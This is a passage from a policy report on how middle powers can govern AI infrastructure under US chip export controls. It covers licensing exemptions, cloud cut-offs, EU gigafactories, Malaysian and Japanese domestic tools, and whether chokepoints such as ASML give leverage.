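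A government that seized an AI data centre would face a similar limit. It would have the building and the chips, but the operator could withdraw its engineers and software, and the US government could refuse replacement chips. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares countries' efforts to control AI with their earlier struggle for control of oil. Seizure is less promising for AI than it was for oil, because a nationalised oilfield can produce for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years.

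### Who gets chips without a licence

The US rule of 19 November 2026 singled out Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries over chip diversion. How easily a recipient in these countries can get advanced chips now depends on its owner's nationality. American-owned recipients are exempt from the new licence, and the exporter only has to report each transaction to the Commerce Department the following month.

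Suppose Microsoft and YTL, a Malaysian company, each want 1,000 H100s for neighbouring data centres in Johor. Microsoft's chips are exempt from the licence requirement and can ship at once, but YTL's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait for a case-by-case decision, even if YTL has no Chinese customers. The exemption covers only this licence, so Microsoft would still need permission to rent more than the threshold amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

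The US government justifies the licence by citing the risk of diversion. American ownership makes enforcement easier, since US officials can question the parent company's managers, demand its records and prosecute it at home. But ownership is an imperfect guide to a company's honesty, as several of the smuggling cases US prosecutors have brought involve companies in California and Texas.

Another explanation for the exemption is commercial. BIS says the government is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology", and the exemption gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft an advantage over local competitors. Head Topics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* names the same three companies among those that benefit. Nobody has shown that this advantage was the purpose, and the enforcement argument would be enough to explain the exemption.

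Delay is the most direct cost to local firms. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s in constant use earn about $1.5 million a month, so a company that waits three months for a licence loses about $4.4 million in revenue and may also lose the customer. Lenders may charge more for a project whose chips might never arrive. These costs fall on companies that invest in their own AI infrastructure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists YTL in Malaysia and Siam.AI in Thailand among them. Such companies could probably avoid the licence by leasing their buildings to an American cloud company that installs its own chips, but they would then be landlords instead of cloud providers.

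The five governments reacted cautiously. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply and said he did not know how the rule would affect their financing, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help US officials inspect sites. He wanted to protect supply to local companies and data centres, whose chips he said the government already tracks. He was less worried about chips that companies only invoice through Singapore, which accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only about 1 percent of the chips.

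### When a provider cuts off a foreign customer

On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 percent. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. The EU's sanctions have no force in India, and no Indian or American authority had ordered the suspension, but Microsoft does so much business in Europe that EU law affected how it treated a customer in Mumbai. Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on its own reading of EU law and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July and said it was in talks with the EU about keeping them running.

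Two months later Microsoft, a private company based in Washington State, cut off some services to a foreign military customer without any government asking it to. *The Guardian* had reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. He said the company had examined its own business records and had not read the customer's files.

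Governments can also make providers hand over data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to produce data they control when they receive a valid legal order, wherever the servers are. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said it had not happened. Since August 2026, courts and prosecutors in the EU have had a similar power to order companies that offer services there to produce evidence stored elsewhere.

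Microsoft promised European customers in April 2025 that it would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise is useful against a weak order, but a lawsuit takes months, and a company normally has to obey in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. Anthropic, for example, disagreed with the US government's order of June 2026 but still cut off its customers.

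### Does private ownership weaken the state?

Those who think private ownership weakens governments' control over AI can point first to gaps in what governments know. Epoch AI has to estimate who owns the chips because no public register exists, and officials who want to know what a model can do often have to ask its developer. Companies can also refuse terms and lobby against new rules. Nvidia campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in late 2025. Barnett includes company influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, although he classes it as reversible.

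Some companies can credibly threaten to move away. Manus, an AI developer founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The threat is weaker from a company that owns data centres, because it can build the next one elsewhere but cannot move the existing ones or the market they serve. When a Chilean court partly annulled the approval for a Google data centre in February 2024 because of concerns about groundwater, Google withdrew the design and said it would propose one cooled by air.

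Concentrated ownership can also make a government's work easier. A rule that five companies obey covers 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the US government can summon all five chief executives. Through them it can reach a large part of the data-centre capacity in other countries without inspectors or treaties there. It can also enforce its export rules against foreign companies. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay the US Commerce Department a $36 million penalty for selling Huawei about $72 million of sensors and software that it had made outside the United States and had no US licence to sell.

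The answer therefore depends on the country. The US government gives up some information and freedom of action to its companies, but it can use them to carry out its policy abroad. A state-owned industry might not allow this, since many countries would hesitate to let a foreign government run their data centres. Malaysia and the Netherlands find the same companies harder to command, because a US order can conflict with a local one and the parent company has more to lose in the United States. These governments would have more authority over a locally owned operator, but it would still need American chips, and in Malaysia it would now need a licence to get them.

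## What a middle power can govern at home

A middle power usually cannot give orders to Nvidia or Microsoft, but it can decide how much its economy and public services depend on them. Politicians call this AI sovereignty. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure. They conclude that almost no country can be sovereign over every layer, because the minerals, chip factories, cloud services and models are spread across different countries. Brookings, which published the study, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, and the conclusion suits companies that sell abroad. It is still hard to dispute while one firm makes all the EUV scanners. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also considers total self-reliance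 unachievable.

### The cut-off test

A country can roughly gauge its position by asking which services would still run, and for how long, if a foreign supplier or government cut off chips, cloud services or model access tomorrow.

A service that relies on a hosted model stops as soon as it loses access, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. Losing a cloud provider is usually worse, because the customer's data and software may also be on the provider's machines.

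Losing the supply of new chips stops nothing on the first day. Chips already in the country work until they break. If a share f of them fails each year and nobody can replace them, then from a starting number N

chips left after t years = N × (1 − f)ᵗ

While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta recorded 220 faults in the processors or memory of 16,384 H100s over 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, which is too pessimistic, about 9 percent of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would still have about 6,200 after five years. The remaining chips would be slow compared with newer ones by then, and demand would have grown, so a chip embargo would do harm mainly by preventing expansion.

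A country can do well on one part of this test and badly on another, and the result can change within a year or two as projects open.

### Noetra

Noetra, the Japanese developer of AI models for robots and factories, has 44 investors, with Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda at the core. Japan's economy ministry supports it through a one-trillion-yen programme. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts the first year's investment at 387.3 billion yen, more than half the size of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025.

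NVIDIA (2026) describes a planned 140-megawatt site with 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips and Nvidia's central processors, network and overall design. Noetra expects construction to start in April 2027 and operation to begin in June 2028. Until then, it will develop its models on machines run by Japanese providers.

If the US government stopped chip exports to Japan now, Noetra would lose the cluster but could continue its first project, a reasoning model it plans to build in phases from the current fiscal year. Its model for text, images, video and audio, planned for fiscal 2028, would probably be late or smaller.

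An order in July 2028, a month after the planned opening, would do less harm because the chips would already be in Japan. Noetra hopes to have a model that understands physical surroundings by fiscal 2030, which ends in March 2031. Even at the pessimistic failure rate, about 21,000 of the 27,500 chips would still work by then, so Noetra could probably finish the model. But it would get no repairs or software updates from Nvidia and could not enlarge the cluster.

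The finished models are the safest part of the project. NVIDIA says Noetra's pretrained weights will be broadly available to Japanese developers and companies. A factory that runs a copy on its own machines could keep working through either cut-off.

Such an order is unlikely at present, and advanced chips can normally go to Japan without a licence. IDC calls the arrangement "a sovereignty built on dependence", in which Japan seeks to own the data and the models while Nvidia holds the computing technology. IDC is more worried about the investors, because the project needs confidential factory data from 44 companies, some of which compete with one another, and they may not share it.

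### Four strategies and a modular one

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies for countries that cannot match the United States and China in AI and do not want to submit to them.

| Strategy | Example | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise in one part of the supply chain | Netherlands | the speciality stays essential and the company stays in the country | heavy investment in a guess about future demand |
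| Align with one superpower | United Arab Emirates | that superpower stays willing and able to supply | little room to manoeuvre, and exclusion from the rival's technology |
| Share with other countries | EU | members trust one another and keep to joint decisions | slow coordination |
| Hedge among several suppliers | Japan, Singapore | skilled staff and no urgent military threat | systems that are hard to combine, and suspicion from every side |

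*Based on Chatham House; some costs restated.*

Specialising can fail even when a country picks the right field. Google bought the British AI developer DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss, though many people in Britain took it as a compliment at the time. A country that specialises therefore needs investment screening as well as good engineers.

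The Emirates had capital and energy to offer, so they negotiated their alignment from a strong position and got easier access to chips than Malaysia has. But they would do poorly on the cloud part of the cut-off test. OpenAI and Oracle operate the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, so its services could stop on the day the companies withdrew, even though the chips would still be there. The country could fall back on the open-weight Falcon models, which a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi has published since 2023, but local engineers would have to know how to run them on a site that Americans had been operating. Chatham House advises aligned countries to keep such staff and to write the conditions for any suspension into the agreement.

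Singapore spreads its risk by using both American and Chinese technology. The government works with Amazon Web Services to help businesses adopt AI, and in November 2025 the national programme AI Singapore released a model for South-East Asian languages that it had adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. An American order could stop the cloud services but could not remove the downloaded model, and a Chinese export ban would affect only later versions of Qwen. Small countries with fewer specialists would find this mix hard to maintain.

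Brookings argues for what it calls modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would pool what is too expensive for each alone, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, but each would keep control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other places where buyers care who operates a system.

This plan assumes that such buyers will pay extra for a supplier under a trusted government. It needs them to, because Chinese companies would probably win on price. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The plan also depends on governments promising to buy the results. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project. Airbus had a balance sheet and launch customers with binding orders, while Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that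 any one party was responsible for.

Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but says the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It also expects the US government to object, perhaps by attaching new licence conditions to chips. Existing members of Pax Silica would have to consider that risk before joining.

### The case for importing

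Leicht, who co-wrote a report on how the US government could promote AI exports to its allies, thinks middle powers should buy the best American models on good terms and mostly stop trying to build rivals. Companies with weaker AI may lose customers to foreign competitors, and a country with weaker AI than its attackers is less able to defend itself. No middle power has the chips, energy and capital to reach the frontier. A national champion that always seems close to catching up can do harm, because ministers keep waiting for it and may push public offices to use inferior products in the meantime.

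He proposes "compute for access" deals. A country would host data centres for a foreign developer, and the developer would guarantee the government and local companies access to its models under an agreement that both governments support. Ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable because the developer can change the price or withdraw a model at any time.

Leicht separates three dangers that need different remedies:

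- A supplier may raise prices. The remedy is software that works with several suppliers' models.
- A supplier may ration computing power, perhaps because it needs the chips for its own training. Buying from data centres in several countries reduces this danger.
- A government may cut off access entirely. Leicht thinks no country can avoid this risk completely, but secure domestic data centres for national security work would limit the damage, as would a weaker model from a close ally. European countries could share the French developer Mistral for this purpose.

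Leicht expects total cut-offs to be rare because they would ruin the exporting country's reputation. The June 2026 order weakens that argument because it cut off foreign customers that US officials had no dispute with. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped them, since the company had to obey the order. An agreement between governments might have brought an earlier exemption.

Both Leicht and Brookings want a fallback for emergencies. They disagree about how much more to spend on domestic models. The right amount depends on how much a country loses by using a model that is some months behind. Developers of translation tools may hardly notice the difference, but banks and cyber defence agencies probably would.

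### What domestic law can reach

Whichever strategy a government chooses, it has a similar set of tools at home.

| Tool | Example | Governs | Main cost | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power permits | Malaysia's planned charge for reserved power | compute | investment may go elsewhere | data centres abroad |
| Disclosure duties | Malaysia's planned data-centre law | chips, compute | reporting and audits | users hidden behind a tenant |
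| Re-export permits | Malaysia, since July 2025 | chips | delays to lawful trade | remote access |
| Review of critical suppliers | Japan's act of 2022 | equipment and software, including compute | slower projects | orders from the supplier's government |
| Public compute | EU gigafactories | compute | up to €10 billion | the supply of new chips |
| Portability rules | EU Data Act | cloud compute | software and data kept in two places | an overnight cut-off |
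| Reserve stocks | proposed at Brookings | chips | stored chips go out of date | newer chips |
| Open-weight fallback | Singapore, Noetra | weights | chips and staff to run the model | future versions |

Laws on the models themselves are mostly weak. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose models in twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. None of those outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A government has little power over a foreign developer that it can neither license nor tax, so most binding duties fall on the companies that deploy the models.

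### Permits and disclosure in Malaysia

Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other input to AI. A government that controls the grid can decide how many data centres open, where, and sometimes who runs them. Singapore did all three in 2023, when it allocated about 80 megawatts to four applicants, including Microsoft and a group involving ByteDance. But its pause on new data centres from 2019 to 2022 had helped send the industry across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia.

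Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, and its government now wants closer control over them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, operators will have to pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for the full 100. This discourages hoarding of capacity and makes it more expensive to keep a nearly empty building as cover for chips that have gone to China.

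Re-export permits address the smuggling directly. Since 14 July 2025, anyone exporting advanced AI chips of American origin from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has needed a permit, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). They must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice if the chips are not already on Malaysia's list of strategic items. The permit does not govern who uses the chips that stay in Malaysia. On 12 November 2026, reporters asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. He said he could not see which law to use if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Six days later, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that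 Malaysia was investigating the unit.

The planned disclosure law would fill part of this gap. Data-centre companies would have to report their chip imports, electricity use, site locations, operators and largest customers. The government expects to present the bill to parliament in 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers.

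Some operators may not have the details either. In a colocation centre, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own servers and may rent them to others. An analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post says most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. A reporting duty can override those agreements, but operators still can't report details their tenants haven't given them.

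Power readings are only a rough check on the number of chips. A site drawing 13 megawatts could be running 10,000 H100s at full rated power or more than 13,000 at three-quarters power. Operators may also store chips for months before installing them. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable checks would need physical audits or a way to track individual chips. The minister has not said whether the law will provide for either.

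The duty would cover only chips under US export control. That makes it useful to American investigators but less useful for Malaysia's own planning. If American supplies stopped, the Malaysian government would want to know how many Chinese chips its data centres had, because those might be the only ones it could still replace.

### Supplier reviews and subsidies in Japan

Japan's 2022 act applies earlier, before an operator installs critical equipment. Officials normally have 30 days to review the operator's plan and can extend that to four months. They might find that a power company's control software depends on a model hosted abroad, and recommend a substitute that runs locally. They cannot stop a foreign government from giving orders to the supplier, so the review is most useful if it leads the operator to prepare for such orders.

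The same act lets the government subsidize supplies it considers critical, which have included cloud computing since 2022. In April 2024 the economy ministry promised five Japanese companies up to 72.5 billion yen for AI computing. Noetra will first use Japanese-run capacity of this kind. Without it, the company would have to wait for its own cluster or rent from foreign providers.

### The EU's gigafactories

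The EU's supercomputing body opened the AI gigafactory tender on 30 July 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), industry-led groups will build and run the sites, and the EU and participating governments will buy computing time from them. Eighteen member states have joined. The guaranteed purchases should make it easier for the owners to raise more than €20 billion privately.

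The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU payment for each site:

| | Up to four smaller sites | Up to three larger sites | EU total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| Phase two | €400 million each | €800 million each | €4 billion |

*Totals calculated from the maximum payments.*

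National governments will match these amounts, which brings the maximum to €10 billion. The EU has only the €1 billion for phase one available now. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that the other €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which politicians have not yet agreed. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion of investment. Phase one would therefore give a larger site at most €400 million of public money, a tenth or less of its eventual cost.

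Potential bidders also doubt that there will be enough customers. Very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to industry sources quoted by another outlet and relayed by Fakti.bg. The tender requires sites to divide their capacity equally between training and use, but these sources put current demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent use. Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, estimates that an operator would need annual sales of €300 million to €400 million to break even (Marchandon, 2026, *OVHcloud CEO says public commitment for EU AI gigafactories too small*). Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI projects can leave governments with stranded or underused investments, and this risk clearly applies to the gigafactories.

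Some companies are still willing to risk investing in AI gigafactories. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a bid for linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Deutsche Telekom, however, remains wary of the economics.

Bidding for the EU's AI gigafactories was due to end on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for smaller sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could complete their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for larger sites is now 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called an earlier postponement very regrettable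 but hoped the projects could start within a year.

A gigafactory run by European companies should pass the cloud part of the cut-off test but would do less well on chips, because the Commission has signed letters of intent to secure the hardware with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American. The project is most exposed in phase two, when each site has to double or triple its number of processors. An American refusal to supply them would leave the sites at their phase-one size.

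### Portability, spare chips and fallback models

Portability means a customer can move its data and software to another provider. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a cloud customer has to give at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. Providers may not charge for switching after 12 January 2027. These rules also apply to American companies that serve customers in the EU.

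They would help a ministry that was unhappy with its provider's prices, but two or three months is too slow in an emergency. Microsoft suspended Nayara's services within days of the EU's sanctions, and a provider under a government order might not be allowed to help with a transfer at all. To survive a cut-off, a ministry needs a recent copy of its data somewhere else and staff who have practised starting the service there. Chatham House recommends reserved funds and alternative suppliers with contracts agreed in advance. Public buyers could require all this in their tenders. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add criteria other than price, though Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many purchases.

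Brookings also suggests that middle powers buy and store advanced chips together. Japan has stockpiled rare metals since 1983, but chips, unlike metals, become obsolete, because Nvidia releases faster ones almost every year. Keeping spares for repairs makes more sense than building a large reserve. If 9 percent of chips fail each year, a data centre with 10,000 H100s needs 900 replacements annually, costing $27 million at $30,000 each. A five-year supply would cost $135 million, nearly half as much as the original chips, and most of it would be out of date before anyone needed it.

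An open-weight model is the cheapest fallback for services that now depend on a hosted one. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, though still a form of dependence. Leicht objects that open models are usually a generation behind and that Chinese developers might stop publishing them. China's proposed export controls make a halt more plausible, but it would affect future models. For an emergency, a government needs model weights already stored on its own machines, enough chips to run the model, and software it has tested with the replacement. Testing is easy to neglect, but it matters because a program written for one model often gives worse results with another.

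### Is the spending too small to matter?

Even if the gigafactories attract the full €30 billion (about $35 billion), that would be only 5 percent of what the five largest American companies expect to invest in 2026 alone. Brookings notes that the public commitment has shrunk since the Commission announced the plan in February 2025. Leicht adds that the most ambitious middle-power projects aim for the capacity American companies had a year earlier, and those companies are still building.

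The Commission expects the gigafactories and the existing smaller AI factories to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity, according to Quartz (2026). According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the smaller gigafactories must eventually have three times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory, and the larger ones at least four times as many. If that factory is JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, seven complete sites would have about 576,000. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's B200, they would equal roughly 1.3 million H100s, or three-quarters of what OpenAI used in December 2025. Europe would reach that figure only if phase two went ahead, and OpenAI will have far more by then.

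Governments can also use money they already spend. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the public money for the gigafactories. Only a small part of that goes on computing, but governments can add portability clauses to contracts or promise to buy from a new supplier within their existing budgets. Developers with modest resources have also produced respectable models. South Korea's science ministry, citing Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts eight from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

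These sums are too small to fund a rival to the leading American developers, but keeping essential services running is much cheaper. Ten thousand H100s cost about $300 million, less than 3 percent of the €10 billion. They could hold roughly 770 copies of a one-terabyte model, each able to answer many users at once. That would probably be enough to keep hospitals, tax offices and emergency services working with an older model.

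An older model is a poor substitute in cyber defence, where attackers may have models close to the best. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. A country outside such a group can't replace that access with a reserve of chips or a copy of last year's model weights.

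## Whether control of a critical input gives a middle power leverage

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each dominate a stage of chip production that American companies depend on. In theory, their governments could use that position to deter a cut-off instead of only preparing for one. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that Europe's chokepoints can deter both the United States and China, and Sandbu's *It is time for Europe to weaponise its chokepoints* (2026) calls on Europeans to use them. So far, China has gained more from using its chokepoints than any middle power has.

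### Weaponized interdependence

The theory behind the argument comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which disputed the view that trade makes countries vulnerable to one another in roughly equal measure. Global networks tend to develop hubs that carry most of the traffic. A government with authority over a hub can gather information from that traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect").

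A state also needs domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both collect information and exclude other countries. On the internet, the US government could collect information but lacked the institutions to demand that companies cut other states off. Farrell and Newman's 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article returns to the subject. According to Farrell's summary, *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published on Programmable Mutter, the article argues that the United States must now adapt to a world in which other powers have chokepoints too.

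Applied to a middle power, the argument runs as follows:

1. The country hosts a stage of supply that others cannot soon replace.
2. Its government can restrict that stage.
3. The target would suffer more from a restriction than the country itself.
4. The target believes the threat.
5. So the target gives way.

The conclusion needs one more thing, because the target also considers what giving way would cost. If p is the probability it assigns to the restriction, D the damage and C the cost of conceding, it gives way only if

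p × D > C

Even a threat of enormous damage can fail if nobody expects it to be carried out, or if the target would rather suffer the damage than give up what is demanded.

### How strong the monopolies are

Fishman (2026) argues in *How to Fight an Economic War* that, for an input to be a chokepoint, a country or a group of close allies should hold close to 90 percent of the market, and buyers should have no short-term substitute. China's large share of the medical mask market did not meet this standard. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its medical masks from China and soon ran short, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

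Two of the four countries clearly meet Fishman's market-share test today. The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine, and Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 percent. South Korea's share of high-bandwidth memory can be calculated from Akimitsu's figures. The leading supplier has 57 percent, which contributes 57² = 3,249 to a concentration index of 4,174. That leaves 925 for the other two suppliers, or about 21.5 percent each. Two of the three suppliers are Korean, and together they have about 79 percent. The third, Micron, is American, so a Korean embargo would leave the United States with a much smaller domestic supplier.

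Japan's best-known chokepoint is photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that factories spread on a wafer before printing. Press estimates in 2019 put Japan's share of world production at about 90 percent. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply the coating for EUV printing.

| Host | Stage | Share of world supply | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | 100% | July 2026 |
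| Taiwan | advanced logic chips | about 90% | May 2026 |
| South Korea | high-bandwidth memory | about 79% | July 2026 |
| Japan | photoresist | about 90% | 2019 |
| China | refined rare earths | about 90% | spring 2026 |

*The Taiwanese figure counts chips by where they are made, and the Korean one by the nationality of the company.*

The first premise holds best for ASML. Developing EUV lithography cost tens of billions of dollars, and the machine's light source fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. But the machine also depends on chokepoints in Germany, where Zeiss has a monopoly on the mirrors, and in the United States, where an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source.

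### What the host government can restrict

Export control is a national power in the EU, so the Dutch government licenses ASML's sales. In 2019 ASML was about to send its first EUV machine to China. According to Reuters, the machine contained too little American technology for US rules to apply, so US officials had to persuade the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale.

In October 2023 the US government extended its rules to some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines bound for advanced chip factories, however small their American content. DUV light has a longer wavelength than EUV, but Chinese engineers can still make fairly advanced chips with it by printing each layer several times. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted matching controls, which returned the licensing of these machines to the Dutch government. When the US government applied the foreign direct product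 rule to more chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

ASML could hardly avoid these rules by removing American parts, because besides the light source it depends on measuring tools from San Jose, chips designed with American software, and a US Energy Department licence for the EUV technology.

South Korea has even less freedom over sales to China. Under the December 2024 rules, Samsung and SK Hynix need a US licence to sell high-bandwidth memory to China. Both also run memory factories there that use American equipment. In August 2025 the US government withdrew their standing permission to import this equipment, and later gave them one-year licences for 2026.

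These rules limit what allied governments may allow, but they don't require ASML to deliver machines to Intel or require SK Hynix to supply Nvidia. The Dutch or Korean government could therefore still legally block supplies to the United States, and the argument that middle powers have leverage depends on their being able to do so.

### Who would lose more

Refusing the United States would hurt the Netherlands at once. Casteels (2026) notes in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that ASML earned less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue in Europe. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American factories, the US government could cut off ASML's supply of light sources, and ASML would soon be unable to build EUV machines for anyone. The US government could also retaliate through finance or defence, where the Netherlands has little to threaten in return.

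The other three countries depend even more on American protection. About 28,500 US troops are stationed in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan. Taiwan relies on American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks, and an embargo on the United States would put both at risk. Taiwan is also vulnerable further up the supply chain. The Stimson Center reports that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

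The companies have their own interests as well, and ASML has good reason to resist any restriction on its sales, including one that would serve Dutch foreign policy. China provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and 19 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue there.

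### What former officials remember

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, tests whether ASML gave the Dutch government influence over the United States. Dylan interviewed former senior US and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 negotiations over DUV exports to China, and coded their answers. Dylan chose ASML as a "most likely" case because a chokepoint that strong should produce leverage if any does.

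Some of the evidence does suggest that the Netherlands had leverage. In October 2022 the US government restricted its own toolmakers first, and an official called this a "down payment" on allied cooperation. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 to limit exports but did not introduce controls until June, and then they let ASML keep shipping some of the restricted machines. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

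Dylan's interviews weaken this reading. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024 after American complaints. The size of ASML's sales had surprised the Dutch government too. Interviewees supported the view that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure. Former US officials said they could have imposed the foreign direct product rule at any time, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly to protect the alliance, and partly because they feared that allies would design American parts out of their products. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

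In the inequality, D was large but p was close to zero. Former officials may remember themselves as less worried than they were, but it would be odd for all of them to forget a threat that shaped the policy.

Dylan draws three conditions from the case. The leading power must be unable to replace the input easily, it must lose more than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation long enough. ASML was a most-likely case only for the first condition. The Netherlands is poorly placed to meet the third, so its failure doesn't prove that a less dependent country with an equally strong chokepoint would fail.

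### When middle powers have tried

Japan used its control of chemical supplies against South Korea in July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies in the Second World War. It began to require individual licences to export photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a third material to South Korea. South Korea complained to the WTO and paid domestic companies to develop substitutes. Its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2022, although Japan still supplied most of its photoresist.

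Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to pay the victims from a Korean fund. The proposal was a real concession, but it came almost four years after the restrictions began and under a different government. Shared worries about North Korea and China probably explain it better than the chemical restrictions do.

Taiwan's attempt was shorter. In September 2025 it announced controls on exports of 47 products, including chips, to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there. It suspended the controls two days later, saying South Africa had asked for talks. South African officials had meanwhile pointed out that chipmakers need their country's palladium.

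Neither case involved a great power, but US tariffs offer a rough comparison with one that did. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the US government agreed basic tariff rates of 15 percent with the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and 10 percent with Britain, whose chip industry is much smaller. Trade balances explain much of the difference, but control of chokepoints evidently did not get the others a lower rate. Taiwanese companies also promised to invest $250 billion in the United States.

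The Netherlands now faces a harder test in the MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026. The bill would press allies to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing DUV machines in China, and would apply US rules directly if they did not. ASML's finance chief has said a complete ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

The Dutch government called the bill's reach "unacceptable" and sent a delegation to lobby against it. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament that "we will not simply be told what to do" and that countermeasures were possible. The EU's trade commissioner, however, reportedly asked ministers to be discreet to avoid an American backlash (Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*). By 4 December, according to Eastland, congressional leaders had approved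 adding the act to the defence bill. They had softened the servicing ban into a licence requirement, which helps ASML, but the change can't be credited to Dutch pressure alone because American toolmakers also wanted relief.

### China's rare earths

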